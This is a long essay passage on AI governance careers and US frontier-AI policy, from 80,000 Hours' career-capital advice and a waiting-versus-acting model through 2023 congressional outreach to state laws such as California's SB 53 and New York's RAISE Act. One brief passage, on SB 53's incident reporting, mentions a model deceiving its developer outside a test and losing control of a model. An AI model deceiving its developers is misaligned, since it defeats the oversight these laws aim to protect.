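80,000 Hours cited the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when several people can each take the same action alone. Suppose ten congressional aides can each launch a harmful bill, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is a good reason for newcomers to consult others before they act, but it applies just as much when there are hundreds of proposals to choose from.

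80,000 Hours also had practical reasons to recommend government work. Until shortly before the review, it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in it, while policy jobs had room for hundreds of people. The early steps were also fairly low-risk, because someone who studied machine learning or worked for a politician could later move into another area of policy or a different career.

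Muehlhauser tied his advice to the shortage most explicitly. In 2021 he wrote that, "given the lack of strategic clarity", people should choose projects and jobs based more on what they would learn about themselves and the career capital they would gain. He called the advice fairly tentative and hoped some readers would think the matter through and do something quite different.

He also suggested that people spend many years earning credibility, so that they would be well placed during a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that mattered most for transformative AI. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He expected many of the key decisions to come from technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and from AI companies with very large computing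 resources. But he conceded in a footnote that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch, and that they would be hard to recognise at the time.

Another option was to help more capable longtermists enter the field, for example by getting a job with the power to hire. People could also work on the strategic questions, though he warned that several had tried without clear success. Those who lacked the background could take on a narrow question from someone more experienced, even if they didn't fully understand why the answer mattered.

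### Dafoe's case for research as preparation

Flynn saw the lack of concrete proposals as a stage that would end once the field had answered the strategic questions. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, thought instead that some of the most important proposals could not usefully exist until shortly before they were needed.

His argument starts with the people who will one day make important decisions about AI, perhaps company executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state. Research is useful if it helps them decide well, which it could do by providing a technical solution, a strategic insight, or a trusted adviser who has spent years thinking about the problem.

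Dafoe contrasted two ways of valuing such work. In the "product model", research is worth whatever its answer is worth, as with a project to develop a Covid-19 vaccine. In the "field building model", most of the value comes from researchers becoming more competent, getting to know one another, gaining authority and training junior colleagues. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the research product. For technical AI safety, he thought the product mattered more but still accounted for less than half of the value.

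Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need some kind of global control. But nobody in 1913 could have drafted the agreement. When governments tried in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, and the personalities of people like Truman and Stalin. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and Dafoe thought that Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted the plan and argued for it poorly.

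Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance would be "almost guaranteed to fail". He still thought people should try to write one, because they would learn from the attempt and could use that knowledge when the real problem arrived.

The nuclear case partly supports him. Experts were able to produce a serious plan at short notice because they already understood the subject. But they failed to get international control, so having the right people ready was not enough.

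Dafoe didn't explain how he arrived at 80%, and he ran a research institute, so he had some interest in the answer. Field building is also much harder to evaluate than a report. If nobody uses a report, its author can find out within a few years, but a researcher who is becoming wiser and better connected may look like a success for decades without ever influencing a decision.

Dafoe partly addressed this by advising most researchers to focus on producing good research anyway and to treat the other benefits as by-products. He added that the research itself would matter more as a problem became urgent and needed a written solution. Someone has to notice when this happens, and researchers used to preparing may not be the first to do so.

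### When is it worth waiting?

All this advice assumes that a person can do more good by preparing to act later than by promoting some policy now. A small model, with purely illustrative numbers, shows what that assumption depends on.

Suppose a policy has a probability p of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise does 100 units of harm. Promoting it now, and succeeding, is worth on average

100p − 100(1 − p) = 100(2p − 1) units.

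Someone who waits may find out whether the policy is good, and will then promote it only if it is. Let r be the chance that they find out in time and still have the influence to get it adopted. Otherwise they do nothing, which is worth zero. Waiting is therefore worth 100pr units, and is better than acting when r is greater than (2p − 1)/p.

| Chance that the policy is good (p) | Value of acting now | Waiting is better if r exceeds |
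| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 0.89 |

If a policy is only slightly more likely to help than to harm, waiting to learn which it would do can be the better choice, even for someone who probably won't find out in time to use the answer. If the probability of helping, p, is 0.55, waiting can be better even with less than a one-in-five chance of finding out in time. At p = 0.8, that chance would need to be at least 75%.

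Waiting looks even better if the possible harm is larger than the possible good. If a bad policy does 200 units of harm, acting at p = 0.8 is worth only 40 units, and waiting is better when r is above 0.5. At p = 0.55, acting does harm on average, so even a tiny chance of learning the answer makes waiting worthwhile. Someone who fears that a mistaken law could set off an arms race is in roughly this position.

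The chance r depends on whether researchers settle the question in time and whether a particular person is then influential enough to use the answer. If these are independent and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, r is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, slightly too low to justify waiting at p = 0.55. If ten years of building career capital doubles the person's chance of having influence, r rises to 0.30 and waiting is clearly better.

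So it was reasonable to tell people to seek influence before anyone knew how they should use it. But career capital increases only a person's chance of gaining influence, not the chance that researchers settle the question. If researchers have a 10% chance of settling it, r can't exceed 0.10 even for someone who is certain to become a cabinet secretary. Flynn's plan for the large group depended on the success of a small group of researchers whom he didn't know how to identify.

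The model also shows a gap in Flynn's advice. He believed that a few recommendations, including government funding for safety research, were already robust. If that means they had a 90% chance of being good, people should have promoted them immediately unless r was above 0.89. Yet he did not suggest that readers lobby for safety funding. He may have thought that students had no standing to lobby and needed career capital first, even to make an obviously good request. In that case, students needed to prepare because they were inexperienced, and a longer list of policies would not have changed that.

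### The objections under Flynn's essay

The reader with an inside view of policy circles agreed with most of the essay but thought Flynn underestimated the downside of waiting. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was hiring for an AI programme. Policymakers in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but they noticed when Vladimir Putin talked about the strategic importance of AI that month. The reader expected governments to make AI policy soon, whatever effective altruists did.

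The model treats doing nothing as worth zero, so it leaves out the harm that other people's bad policies could do during the wait. At p = 0.55 and r = 0.3, waiting is worth 16.5 units and acting is worth 10. Acting is therefore better if it would prevent more than 6.5 units of that harm on average.

The second condition is hard to meet. A legislature that receives a careful proposal may also pass a careless one. Flynn also wanted his readers to take jobs in government, where they could object to bad drafts even if they had no bill of their own. His advice therefore put some people in a position to limit the damage, though it gave them little to propose instead.

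The reader also argued that people who speak early gain influence. Officials who first hear about AI as a safety problem may continue to think about it differently from those who first hear about it as a military advantage. Officials may also keep consulting the people who explained it to them. On this view, people who stay silent gradually lose the influence that career capital is supposed to provide. If someone's chance of being influential falls back from 60% to 30% because others have become the trusted experts, r falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and at p = 0.55 they should have acted.

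A person can become a trusted expert without backing a doubtful policy, by explaining how the technology works or setting out the arguments on both sides of a bill. But officials eventually want to know which side the expert favours, and being told that it is too early to say becomes less useful each time they hear it.

The reader also argued for publishing ideas early because other people would then start to work on them. Critics would find flaws and supporters would fix them, and there would usually be time for this because research rarely becomes policy immediately. If the reader was right, keeping proposals private reduced the chance of finding out which ones were good.

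Another reader doubted that researchers would ever finish the disentangling. They thought trying to foresee every pitfall of a policy was a bit like trying to foresee every pitfall in an AI system's design. It might be better, they thought, to try something, see what happened and improve it, especially since the time for effective action in some areas might be as short as one to five years.

Suppose a government could try a policy at a tenth of its full size, doing 10 units of good or harm, and had a 30% chance of learning from the trial in time whether the policy was good. At p = 0.55, the trial itself is worth 1 unit on average. The chance to go ahead with the rest of a good policy adds 0.3 × 0.55 × 90, or about 15 units. The total of about 16 units is more than the 10 from adopting the whole policy at once, and more than the value of waiting unless r is above about 0.29.

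Flynn had already answered in the essay that governments find it hard to change direction once they have started. A trial is not really a tenth of the size if it creates an agency that then defends its own budget. That objection is much stronger against a licensing law than against proposals such as the small monitoring pilots that Whittlestone and Clark suggested in 2021. Muehlhauser's later doubts about the field's progress suggest that the reader was right to be pessimistic about the research.

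Flynn may even have discouraged some people who could have done disentanglement research. One reader found the essay compelling and concluded that they were probably not good at such research and should leave it to others. This reader suggested a test of one or two pages on an ill-defined question, which many people would spend an afternoon on in return for a grade. Flynn believed that good disentanglement research was easy to recognise once done, so such a test might have been a quick way to find the people he was looking for. Another reader asked for three examples of the research and a list of open questions. Without these, a newcomer would hardly know what to attempt.

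Like Flynn, the commenter with experience of the medical establishment wanted people to work inside governments and companies, on less important issues in the meantime. Flynn wanted them in place to use the answers when they came, but the commenter thought these jobs were where they would learn enough to find the answers.

Similarly, someone else proposed working on problems that politicians already cared about, such as job losses from automation. People could build a reputation that way while staying in contact with the strategy researchers. The same person said they should make it clear that this work was only the start of a larger effort.

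Dafoe later made such a move himself, leaving GovAI for Google DeepMind, although he was already informally advising two of its founders. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that being inside the company helped him better understand the decisions it faced and let him advise many more of the people making them. These gains in knowledge and influence raise both parts of r.

The model leaves out the risk that someone who joins an institution to wait for concrete policy proposals may no longer be looking for them ten years later. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, warns that most colleagues in government will not be prioritising AI safety and that it may be difficult to keep one's work focused on it.

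### Advice that survived the shortage

If advisers told people to build career capital mainly because there were few concrete proposals, that advice should have become less prominent once there were more. 80,000 Hours has published enough guidance since 2021 to check this for at least one adviser.

The shortage persisted in 2023, when 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* stated that "there aren't many concrete and publicly available policy proposals ready for adoption". The organisation concluded that people should develop some, and called this a high priority. It recommended career capital separately, for general reasons that did not depend on the shortage or on AI. It argued that people early in their careers should develop skills, contacts and credentials that they could use when an opportunity came, instead of aiming for one particular job that seemed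 important.

By November 2025 there was much more to promote. California had just enacted a law that required large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. That month, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* offered five rules of thumb for choosing where to work, the first of which was "Prioritise building career capital".

80,000 Hours argued that congressional internships could be useful even though interns don't get to specialise in AI risks and may spend much of their time answering phones. Interns meet people, see how policy is made, and gain a credential that may help them more than an AI job without those benefits. 80,000 Hours also advised readers to look for posts where they would meet a wide range of people, because it is rarely obvious in advance which contacts will matter.

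80,000 Hours also wanted people to prepare for "policy windows", short periods when an issue suddenly gets attention. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Covid-19 turned long-standing biosecurity specialists into trusted government advisers almost overnight. Someone who starts learning about a subject when the window opens may be too late. Flynn had made nearly the same argument in 2017, except that he was waiting for researchers to find an answer rather than for politicians to take an interest.

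The advice about policies themselves had changed. 80,000 Hours now told readers to decide which AI issues mattered most and work backwards to the tools that might address them. Someone worried about AI systems taking over might try to get governments to require safety evaluations before companies deploy powerful models. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse might work on liability rules. 80,000 Hours presented these as illustrations, without claiming they were the best options. Even so, it was telling people to choose, which Flynn had thought in 2017 was premature for most AI policy questions.

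The shortage of proposals therefore seems to explain why advisers told people to hold back from promoting particular policies. It does much less to explain why they recommended government jobs, which offered contacts and experience and far outnumbered research posts.

This is evidence about 80,000 Hours, which might have recommended career capital for almost any field. It is weaker evidence about Muehlhauser, who gave the lack of clarity as his reason and may well have meant it. Having more proposals also doesn't mean having more clarity. In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours tells readers they will need to be comfortable with "genuine uncertainty about whether your work is doing good". Muehlhauser could have given the same warning in 2021, so the uncertainty he cared about may have remained after the shortage ended.

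In its newer guidance, 80,000 Hours also says that someone who expects the most important decisions within three to five years should probably move into AI work sooner, while still building career capital. For example, they could take a shorter master's degree, apply for a fellowship that places people in government, or work for a member of Congress, which often requires only a bachelor's degree. A doctorate can take more than six years, and 80,000 Hours generally doesn't think one is worth the time for a policy career.

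This fits the model, since a shorter deadline leaves less time to learn the answer and to become influential. In 2021, Muehlhauser already guessed that crunch time could begin in 2025. A student who read his post and started a six-year doctorate that autumn would have finished in 2027.

80,000 Hours thought that building some career capital was often still worthwhile unless a reader was highly confident that human-level AI was fairly likely by 2027 or earlier. It had found that people more often overestimated than underestimated how long they would take to become useful in AI policy. Its short summary *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) keeps the same order of priorities, with the instruction to "focus on career capital rather than specialisation".

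The advice to researchers has moved furthest from Flynn's. In *AI policy and strategy research*, 80,000 Hours warns that much AI governance research may prove useless, but cites CSET's early work on export controls as a case where it proved useful. It now wants people to start developing concrete policies "even before we know what those risks will be".

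## What happened when governments began asking in 2023?

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than the model behind the original ChatGPT. Over the next few months, American officials started asking what they should do about AI. The White House invited the heads of several leading AI companies to talk about the risks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comment on how to hold AI developers accountable. In June, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer promised prompt legislation and told people who had been calling for action, "I hear you loud and clear."

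Few officials knew what AI legislation should contain. In August 2023, the Lowdown Blog observed that government leaders mostly offered broad ideas or asked for public input and further study. That month, 28 congressional staffers attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford (Akin, *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford*, 2023). A bipartisan group of four senators held nine forums on AI in late 2023 (Manhattan Institute, *A Playbook for AI Policy*).

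In 2017, Flynn expected that researchers would finish the strategic work first and that many people would then have to mobilise quickly. Instead, politicians became interested before the research was done.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on 17 April, lists measures that Muehlhauser guessed would reduce existential risk from AI. He was giving his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's. He was an unpaid board member of Anthropic, which many of the measures would have covered, though he held no shares in it.

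| Idea | Most specific detail he gave |
| --- | --- |
| Control exports of the most capable AI models | A possible threshold: models trained with as much computing as $1 billion could then buy |
| Require security features on the most advanced chips | Could verify compliance with export controls, or shut chips down remotely |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters of them | Could use the chip threshold from the October 2022 export controls |
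| Track and license the development of frontier models | None |
| Require extra-strict security for frontier models | Covers computers, buildings and staff, including during training |
| Require extra-strict safety testing of frontier models | An independent auditor does some of it |
| Fund particular kinds of research on alignment, interpretability and testing | A warning that loosely specified funding could advance AI capabilities faster than safety |
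| Fund research on defending computer systems | Could focus on the systems used to develop and run frontier models |
| Let AI companies cooperate on safety and security without breaking antitrust law | A narrow exemption |
| Require developers to report certain incidents | Similar to aviation, with many reports kept confidential |
| Clarify when developers are liable for harm | Covers clear physical or financial harm, including from negligent security |
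| Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | A power switch that isn't connected to a network |

All twelve are policy ideas, and none specifies the agency in charge, the penalty or the starting date. The chip-tracking idea is closest to a concrete proposal, because it could use a threshold that officials were already applying. The last is closer to an intermediate goal, since a government could create an emergency shutdown in several quite different ways. Muehlhauser acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the ideas in enough detail to implement immediately, though experts had started drafting details for most of them.

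He began the post by recalling that about two years earlier he had found it hard to know which goals would clearly help. "Much has changed since then," he wrote, but did not say which of his earlier doubts had been resolved, or how. He said that many people had been asking him for policy ideas since the recent advances in AI, and that the political landscape could shift quickly.

He still thought that any of the measures might do more harm than good, and that none had received enough scrutiny. Many experts opposed each one.

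His uncertainty is clearer still in the options he deliberately left out. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, but he thought more analysis could change his mind again. He also guessed that a national research cloud, similar to the shared computing the National Security Commission on AI had proposed, would be unhelpful because it would let more people train dangerous models.

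Muehlhauser was now willing to publicly name a dozen goals he tentatively favoured, a real change from having no list, though he still lacked the strategic clarity he had been missing in 2021.

### What experts agreed that companies should do

Nine days later, GovAI began its survey on what AI companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited replied between 26 April and 8 May. About half of them worked at AI companies, and most of the others were in universities, think tanks or non-profits. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements came from companies' existing or planned practices, published proposals, and conversations with experts.

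On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities both scored 1.9, and audits by third parties scored 1.8. About 98% agreed with each of the three.

Support was weaker for statements that involved governments. Registering large training runs with an appropriate state body scored 1.1, and notifying one before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9. Respondents from AI companies gave notification 0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues speculated that people were unsure which state body would be appropriate. The survey had deliberately left this open, but a legislator would have to specify the body.

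Schuett and colleagues also suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement overall. They saw this as an advantage, because others could start with the practices that had broad support and work out the details. They acknowledged that their invitations had probably favoured people they knew.

### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

Akash Wasil started working on AI governance projects in March 2023 at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. He helped write CAIS's response to the NTIA, which proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI, and wondered what policymakers would think of ideas like this. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, hath interviews Wasil, whose online name is Orpheus, about what he did next.

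Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before going to Washington. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had did not talk about AI risk. Many thought speaking to policymakers was important and neglected, but one fairly prominent person told him not to do it.

This was a small group, and it does not show that the field had ignored government. Another participant in the discussion under the dialogue had the impression that people doing this kind of work had focused on the executive branch, as the former CSET researchers in the Biden White House had. But Congress writes the laws, and the people Wasil asked might have been expected to know how to approach it.

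He emailed staff who worked on technology policy and had about 50 to 70 meetings in May and June, mostly with junior and mid-level aides. He had expected scepticism about human extinction, but the aides had many other priorities and were delighted that somebody would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies were building the most advanced ones. They also wanted to know how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or falling behind China.

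Many staff asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, especially for the licensing regime. He didn't, but he had a response to the NTIA of more than 20 pages. Halfway through the trip, he started bringing a one-page summary. In retrospect, he would have brought a short bill if his organisation had been comfortable with it, because staff seemed to take people with draft legislation more seriously.

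A reader who worked on AI policy in Washington in 2018 was not surprised. In their experience, staff want a finished draft they can rewrite or throw away, and they get annoyed when visitors bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to think of the solution.

To write even a short licensing bill, Wasil would have had to settle questions he was still thinking about, including which part of the government the regulator should belong to and what information it should collect.

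About 10% of the offices said they were considering introducing legislation or playing a major part in someone else's. That is only five to seven offices, if each meeting was with a different one. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help, and thought finding such allies was probably most of what the trip achieved.

Wasil warned that such meetings are hard to judge because staff are supposed to be kind to visitors. The reader with experience in Washington said, more harshly, that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen. A request for draft legislation is somewhat better evidence of interest than a friendly conversation, though staff may also make one to end a meeting politely.

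### Ideas on the shelf

The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who had covered policymaking for many years, thought good proposals were only part of what was needed. In July 2023, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him whether people worried about AI should keep some ambitious ideas in a drawer, ready for a crisis. Klein wanted "ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer", where other people could reach them. He also wanted authors to publish them in detail and critics to test them.

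Klein expected Congress to act after something went wrong, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or a huge scam. Legislators would then adopt whatever ideas were already available, provided the ideas came from people they trusted and had dealt with before. He said a think tank report with only seven readers could still matter if five of them were congressional staffers working on the subject.

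He was struck by how little his friends who worried about AI knew about the people who would make the decisions. They would tell him that AI might kill everyone, but they hadn't read Schumer's speech or heard of Ted Lieu, a congressman working on AI. When he asked Wiblin whose proposals in Congress were most interesting, Wiblin said he wasn't following American policy closely enough to know. Policymakers, meanwhile, were relying heavily on the people building the AI systems.

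Klein recommended setting up small organisations in Washington to publish research and get to know officials. His example was a cryptocurrency group with perhaps six or a dozen staff, which started getting calls when Congress took up the subject because it had already built relationships there. He also cited CSET, where he believed Schumer had given his speech on AI, but 80,000 Hours corrected this to CSIS, a different think tank with a similar name. The correction removes his best evidence that the field's own investment in Washington had helped it reach Schumer, but the cryptocurrency example still supports his general point.

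He doubted that even a good licensing bill would pass Congress easily. Legislators might see it as protecting Google, Meta and Microsoft, which could afford the lawyers, from smaller competitors. He preferred to make developers meet a standard before releasing a product, such as being able to explain how their models reach their answers, though he recognised that this standard might be impossible to meet.

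Wiblin and Klein disagreed about why so few people had gone to Washington. Wiblin said that until recently most people had expected mainstream politicians to take no significant interest, which he now considered "a massive blunder". Klein suspected that people fascinated by AI had preferred to live in San Francisco and work on it.

### Why so few had prepared

Ras1513, a user of the online forum LessWrong, raised the same problem that month in a post titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* The post was mainly about persuading the public, but it also covered policy advocates and political contacts. Ras1513 thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, could have set up a policy group in Washington years before, and that this group could by then have been asking the government to regulate training runs or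 chip production.

One commenter replied that the community had been tiny and that its most capable people already had good uses for their time. The commenter added that it wasn't clear in advance what to ask governments for, so any plan would have needed updating every couple of years. This is close to Flynn's argument for waiting, but it is less convincing for, say, a requirement to report incidents than for a law that depends on the current cost of training a model.

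One commenter, who worked at an AI company, had expected interest to grow gradually and the community's requests to become more ambitious as more people were convinced. Had they foreseen such a sudden change, they would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance. Another person blamed the community's culture, saying the community had relatively few people who got practical things done and sometimes discouraged them from trying to reach a wider audience.

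Dan H, who worked at CAIS, said that by 2022 he already expected a surge of interest, partly because language models were improving quickly on a standard test of knowledge and partly because well-connected people at a party were becoming anxious about AI. He cut back his technical research, ran a competition for arguments about AI risk, and began work on a textbook and an overview of possible catastrophes. These projects would help explain the danger to officials, but legislators who were already convinced would still have needed a bill to introduce.

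Others rejected the idea that the community had been unprepared. They pointed to widespread news coverage, the prominent people who had signed CAIS's public statement on the risk of extinction, and the millions the British government was spending on AI safety. A commenter who had been in Washington for about a year and a half knew 10 to 20 people working on AI policy there fairly well, and had met perhaps a hundred. Most had been working on the subject since before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks and in government. Ras1513 accepted that much more had been going on than was visible on LessWrong.

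### New ideas or old ones?

In the comments under Wasil's dialogue, readers disputed where the proposals of 2023 had come from. One of them, Zach, said that until recently people in AI governance had very few requests to make of governments. Another asked whether this had changed because researchers had finally done enough basic strategy work. Zach said that this was Muehlhauser's claim and mostly agreed with it, citing the opening of the April post. Zach also mentioned the person who had left government because they had nothing to ask for, and invited others to name good requests from before 2022 as counterexamples.

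Somebody else thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the main cause. In this person's view, they made the subject more prominent and respectable, and people in government suddenly wanted concrete suggestions.

A further reply argued that people had mostly become motivated to share thoughts they already had, and that publicly available proposals had not become much more concrete. Wasil probably wrote it, since it makes complaints similar to those in the dialogue. The writer liked Muehlhauser's post but described it as a list of high-level ideas, still far from a bill, an executive order or a treaty.

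Muehlhauser wrote that none of the twelve ideas was original to him. At least five had appeared in some form by 2020: funding for safety research, liability for developers, hardware monitoring, accident reporting and outside audits. He went further than the earlier writers by proposing to make audits and incident reports compulsory.

The database Aird had described, which Abi Olvera compiled with Rethink Priorities, is even better evidence that there were ideas to share. It began with 443 policy ideas, which Olvera gathered between mid-2022 and early 2023 from public reports, correspondence and many private Google Docs. Some of the ideas may have been responses to ChatGPT, which came out partway through this period, but one of the largest sources, Rethink Priorities' survey on intermediate goals, already existed by then.

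The number overstates how prepared the field was. Some entries were duplicates, and Olvera warned that some might have low or even negative impact. Most of the ratings for impact, feasibility and specificity were quick guesses. The database also had a view for researchers looking for ideas that seemed promising but were too vague or too uncertain, which suggests that many of the good ideas were not ready for Congress.

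Access was also restricted, mainly to people already working on catastrophic risks from AI. Olvera asked users not to publicise the details, partly because people might misunderstand the ideas or act on ones that the community did not favour. Contributors could mark an idea as private, so that only relevant Rethink Priorities staff and fewer than ten other people could see it. These were ideas in a drawer, in Klein's terms, and a congressional aide looking for help in 2023 could not have found most of them.

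People offered more policy ideas in 2023. By July, someone had compiled a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas* (2023), and Rethink Priorities had made its survey results available.

New knowledge probably explains some of the change. The October 2022 export controls had given officials a working definition of an advanced chip, and recent analyses had changed Muehlhauser's mind about subsidies. But he identified no discovery that settled the doubts about regulation he had expressed in 2020. Karnofsky still had few tangible suggestions for governments in February 2023, and the next two months were very little time for strategy research to succeed where it had mostly failed since 2017. However, he and Muehlhauser may simply have disagreed.

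The timing fits new demand much better than new research. Muehlhauser published a month after GPT-4 came out. He said he was publishing because people had asked, and he admitted that the ideas needed more work. If research had been the main cause, he would presumably have said more about its findings.

Demand also seems to have made people less reluctant to speak. Holding back a doubtful proposal makes more sense when no law is likely than when the Senate majority leader has promised one and AI companies are already advising the government. One of Flynn's readers had made this argument in 2017, and it was much harder to dismiss by mid-2023. Some people were still reluctant, as the restrictions on Olvera's database and the advice Wasil received show.

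People could share an old idea within days of being asked, but turning it into a bill took much longer. In a later review of the dialogue, Wasil thought it was less useful than before to tell officials that AI mattered for national security, because most of them now accepted this. He still urged people to draft legislation and to write memos with specific requests for specific agencies.

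## Were missing proposals the real constraint, or was it missing political support?

If a lack of proposals had been the only constraint, laws should have followed soon after people wrote proposals down. Two of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas from April 2023, mandatory incident reporting and strict testing with an independent auditor, are a good test of this because American legislators later took up both.

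Both ideas are now law in some form, but passing the laws took much longer than writing the proposals, and legislators cut a lot of what was proposed. People in the field still disagree about which is scarcer, good proposals or politicians who want them. The answer affects whether donors should pay for researchers or for lobbyists.

### From two ideas to three state laws

The federal government acted first, on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. It did not require outside audits and set no penalties of its own. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

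California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was far more demanding. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed it, describes its main provisions. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed protection against cyberattacks, a way to shut down the whole system, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. The developer would also have had to assess the model before deploying it, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk.

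SB 1047 also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and 30% for a repeat offence. For the cheapest model covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

California's SB 1047 was a concrete proposal in nearly every respect, and the legislature passed it 16 months after Muehlhauser published his list. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, even if nobody used them for anything risky. He said it might therefore give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. But Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

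The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The *AI Safety Newsletter* had called it a "weaker sequel" in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), places most duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

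Incident reporting survived in SB 53 in a narrow form. Any developer of a frontier model has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most kinds of incident, such as losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Muehlhauser had wanted something like the system in aviation, where pilots and airlines also report near misses.

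New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the changes in March 2026.

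The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban. It follows California's law closely but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law also leaves out the outside audits that earlier drafts required.

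Illinois restored the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

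The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's transparency requirements and followed its own framework, but doesn't test whether a model is safe. If the company has broken its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports | Testing and audits | Maximum penalty |
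| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | No general duty | Share test results with the government | None in the order itself |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Within 72 hours | Assess models before release; yearly audit from 2026 | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Within 15 days | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
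| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Publish a framework and follow it; yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois also has a requirement that looks a little like a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement contains little beyond the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the law lists no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

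The three laws together act as a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models everywhere, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their legal position is less secure, however. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. The order does not itself override state law, and any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court (JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*). Congress could override the state laws directly. The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January, days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

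### Why the audits disappeared and came back

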